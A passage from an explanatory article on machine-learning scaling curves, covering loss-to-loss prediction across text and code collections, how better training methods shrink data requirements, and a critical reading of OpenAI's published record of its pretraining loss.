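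They then replaced the dataset size in the usual curves with a weighted sum, w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₀n₁₀, where n₁ is the number of photos in the first class and w₁ is that class's fitted weight. If cats have a weight of 2 and ships a weight of 1, adding 1,000 cat photos changes the curve's prediction as much as adding 2,000 ship photos. Fitting the weights takes far more training runs than fitting an ordinary learning curve, so it makes sense only when training is cheap compared with labelling.

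### Curves from different sources

A team that changes suppliers needs to know how much of its old curve still applies. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 language models, 88 on each of six collections of text and code. They paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens from different collections, and scored each on its own kind of text. One formula links the two losses:

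L₁ − E₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the first and second collections, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors. K and κ are constant for a given pair of collections. If the reducible loss on the first collection, L₀ − E₀, is B₀·D^(−β), then the reducible loss on the second, L₁ − E₁, is K·B₀^κ·D^(−κβ), so the exponent is multiplied by κ.

Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes came from comparing StarCoder, which is all code, with SlimPajama, a general text mixture. A team that measured an exponent of 0.30 on one of them should therefore expect one between 0.26 and 0.34 on the other. This difference hardly matters for the next doubling of the data, which cuts the reducible loss by 17 to 21 percent. But cutting the reducible loss to a tenth would take about 2,150 times as much data with an exponent of 0.30, 6,100 times with the lower exponent and 890 times with the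 higher one.

K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. With an exponent of 0.30 and κ = 1, a K of 1.72 means the second collection needs about six times as many tokens to reach the same reducible loss. The formula also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much compute as any in the fit.

Published exponents differ more than this. Luo and colleagues found 0.298 for code and Qin and colleagues 0.435 for text, a ratio of 0.69. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one training recipe for all six collections, so part of the gap between the published exponents probably comes from differences in recipes and fits. The narrow range of κ also applies only to text and code. It may not extend to other fields, since Hestness and colleagues found exponents from 0.066 for words to 0.35 for images.

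A team that already has a curve for one source can save runs by using the formula to fit the relation between that source and a new one, instead of fitting a complete new curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this gave substantially better predictions with as few as eight models trained on the new source.

The formula is less encouraging when a team trains on one source and needs the model to work on another. The floor is then the loss a perfect model of the first source would have on the second, which can be well above the floor for training on the second source directly. For models trained on web text and tested on code, κ was clearly above 1, so equal improvements on web text brought smaller and smaller gains on code. If K = 1 and κ = 2, cutting the reducible loss on web text from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the loss on code by 0.07, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower it by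 only 0.03. Even between two similar text mixtures, the best training set for one was not the best for the other. The validation samples should therefore come from the work the model will do, even if most of the training data comes from elsewhere.

### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

The training method can change the curve as much as the data can. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out samples of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposes loss as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

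The plot shows log-perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to it that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

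This ratio depends heavily on the rate of decline in the slow period. A line that falls by 0.022 a year drops by only about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and early 2026, which is less than the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss barely moved after that, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. Dividing by a rate so close to zero makes the ratio unstable. It would be about 5 if the earlier rate were 0.032 a year, and 13 if it were 0.012. The drop of about 0.12 in nine months is a firmer finding than the ratio.

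A forecast that assumed a fixed training method would not have predicted this. If reducible loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, tripling the data every year multiplies that loss by 3^(−0.3), or 0.72, each year. Each year's drop should then be 28 percent smaller than the last.

### What a better method does to a data requirement

If a new method lowers B and leaves β and E alone, the data requirement for a given target shrinks by the factor (B_new/B_old)^(1/β). The table gives the share of the old requirement that remains:

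| Cut in B | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 70% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 48% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 30% | 3% |

The flatter the curve, the more data a better method replaces. In the invented example from earlier sections, L = 1 + D^(−0.3), a team needs 214 million samples to reach a loss of 1.2. Either cutting B from 1 to 0.8 or lowering the floor from 1.0 to 0.95 would reduce this to 102 million. A team that had just bought the extra 112 million samples would have wasted its money, which is another reason to collect data in rounds.

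After changing its method, a team can check whether the old exponent still holds by repeating the earlier three-size calculation at 1, 4 and 16 million samples. With the old method, the second drop in loss was 0.66 times the first. If the new losses are 1.800, 1.528 and 1.348, the drops are smaller but their ratio is still 0.66, so the exponent is unchanged and the team needs to refit only B and E. If the ratio were clearly different, the team would have to measure the whole curve again.

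### What the record leaves open

The OpenAI record can't show how much of the improvement came from a better method, because it plots results only against release date. The number of unique tokens, the model size and the computing power behind each point are unknown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. That would help to separate computing power from method, although a data forecast would also need D.

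We can infer little about data from the factor of seven. If the loss follows a power law and the data grows by a factor of g each year, the loss falls at a rate of β·ln g·(L − E). For the loss to fall seven times as fast at the same L and β, ln g has to be seven times as large, so g becomes g^7. If OpenAI had been tripling its data every year, it would have had to start multiplying it by 2,187 a year, which is impossible. If its data had been growing by only 20 percent a year, it would have had to multiply it by 3.6 a year, which is plausible.

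The forum user gw takes something like the second view in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The fast decline would then be partly a one-time catch-up and a poor basis for extrapolation. This is informed guesswork, which gw offers as the default explanation.

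There is better evidence from Anthropic that methods matter. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. By the earlier calculation, a run of that size would use only a small part of Epoch's estimated stock of text. But Kaplan's statement is about capabilities, and loss is only one part of them.

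The test set adds more uncertainty. It consists of code, so training on more code would lower this loss without necessarily improving predictions of other text. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's held-out set is small. He is also concerned that the plot may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a model's total loss on a file is 27 nats, its loss per token is 0.90 with 30 tokens and 1.00 with 27 longer ones, although it predicts the file equally well. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have made the slow period after GPT-4 look slower than it was.

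### Why a lower loss may not mean better work

OpenAI has also improved task performance a great deal without improving pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning, a second training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan explains, so it does not reflect the gain.

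Lorica does not name the index, but it is probably the one that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, where o3 scores 147. The best OpenAI score on that index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, about 13 points a year. At that pace, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress. A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have given the two models the same score.

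The change of method did not help equally on all tasks. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, improved at the same rate as before. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

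Even when the method stays the same, equal drops in loss can have very unequal effects on a task. Suppose a task has n steps and the model has to get every step right. If the average loss per step is ℓ and the steps are independent, the chance of success is e^(−nℓ):

| Loss per step | Success, 1 step | Success, 10 steps | Success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.08 | 92% | 45% | 2% |
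| 0.06 | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

Loss falls by 0.02 with each row. The single-step task gains about 2 points every time, while the 50-step task gains 1 point at first and 23 points at the end. A team that measured only the 50-step task at the first two dataset sizes would conclude that more data doesn't help.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can hide progress in a similar way. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test does not change until the right answer becomes the most probable one, even if its probability has been rising for a long time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the right answer, which changed smoothly on their 11 test tasks. For many of these tasks κ was below 1, the opposite of the web-text-to-code case, so the same improvement in pretraining loss lowered the task loss more as the model got better. They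 suspect that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or trained for longer.

A curve of average loss does not show in advance which tasks will improve. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects, by extrapolation, further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

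Loss tracked task completion across EgoScale's five dataset sizes, with the same model and training method throughout. But if a team's task score is still at chance at every size, its loss curve can forecast only how much the next batch of data would lower the loss, and the team has no measurement linking that drop to task performance.
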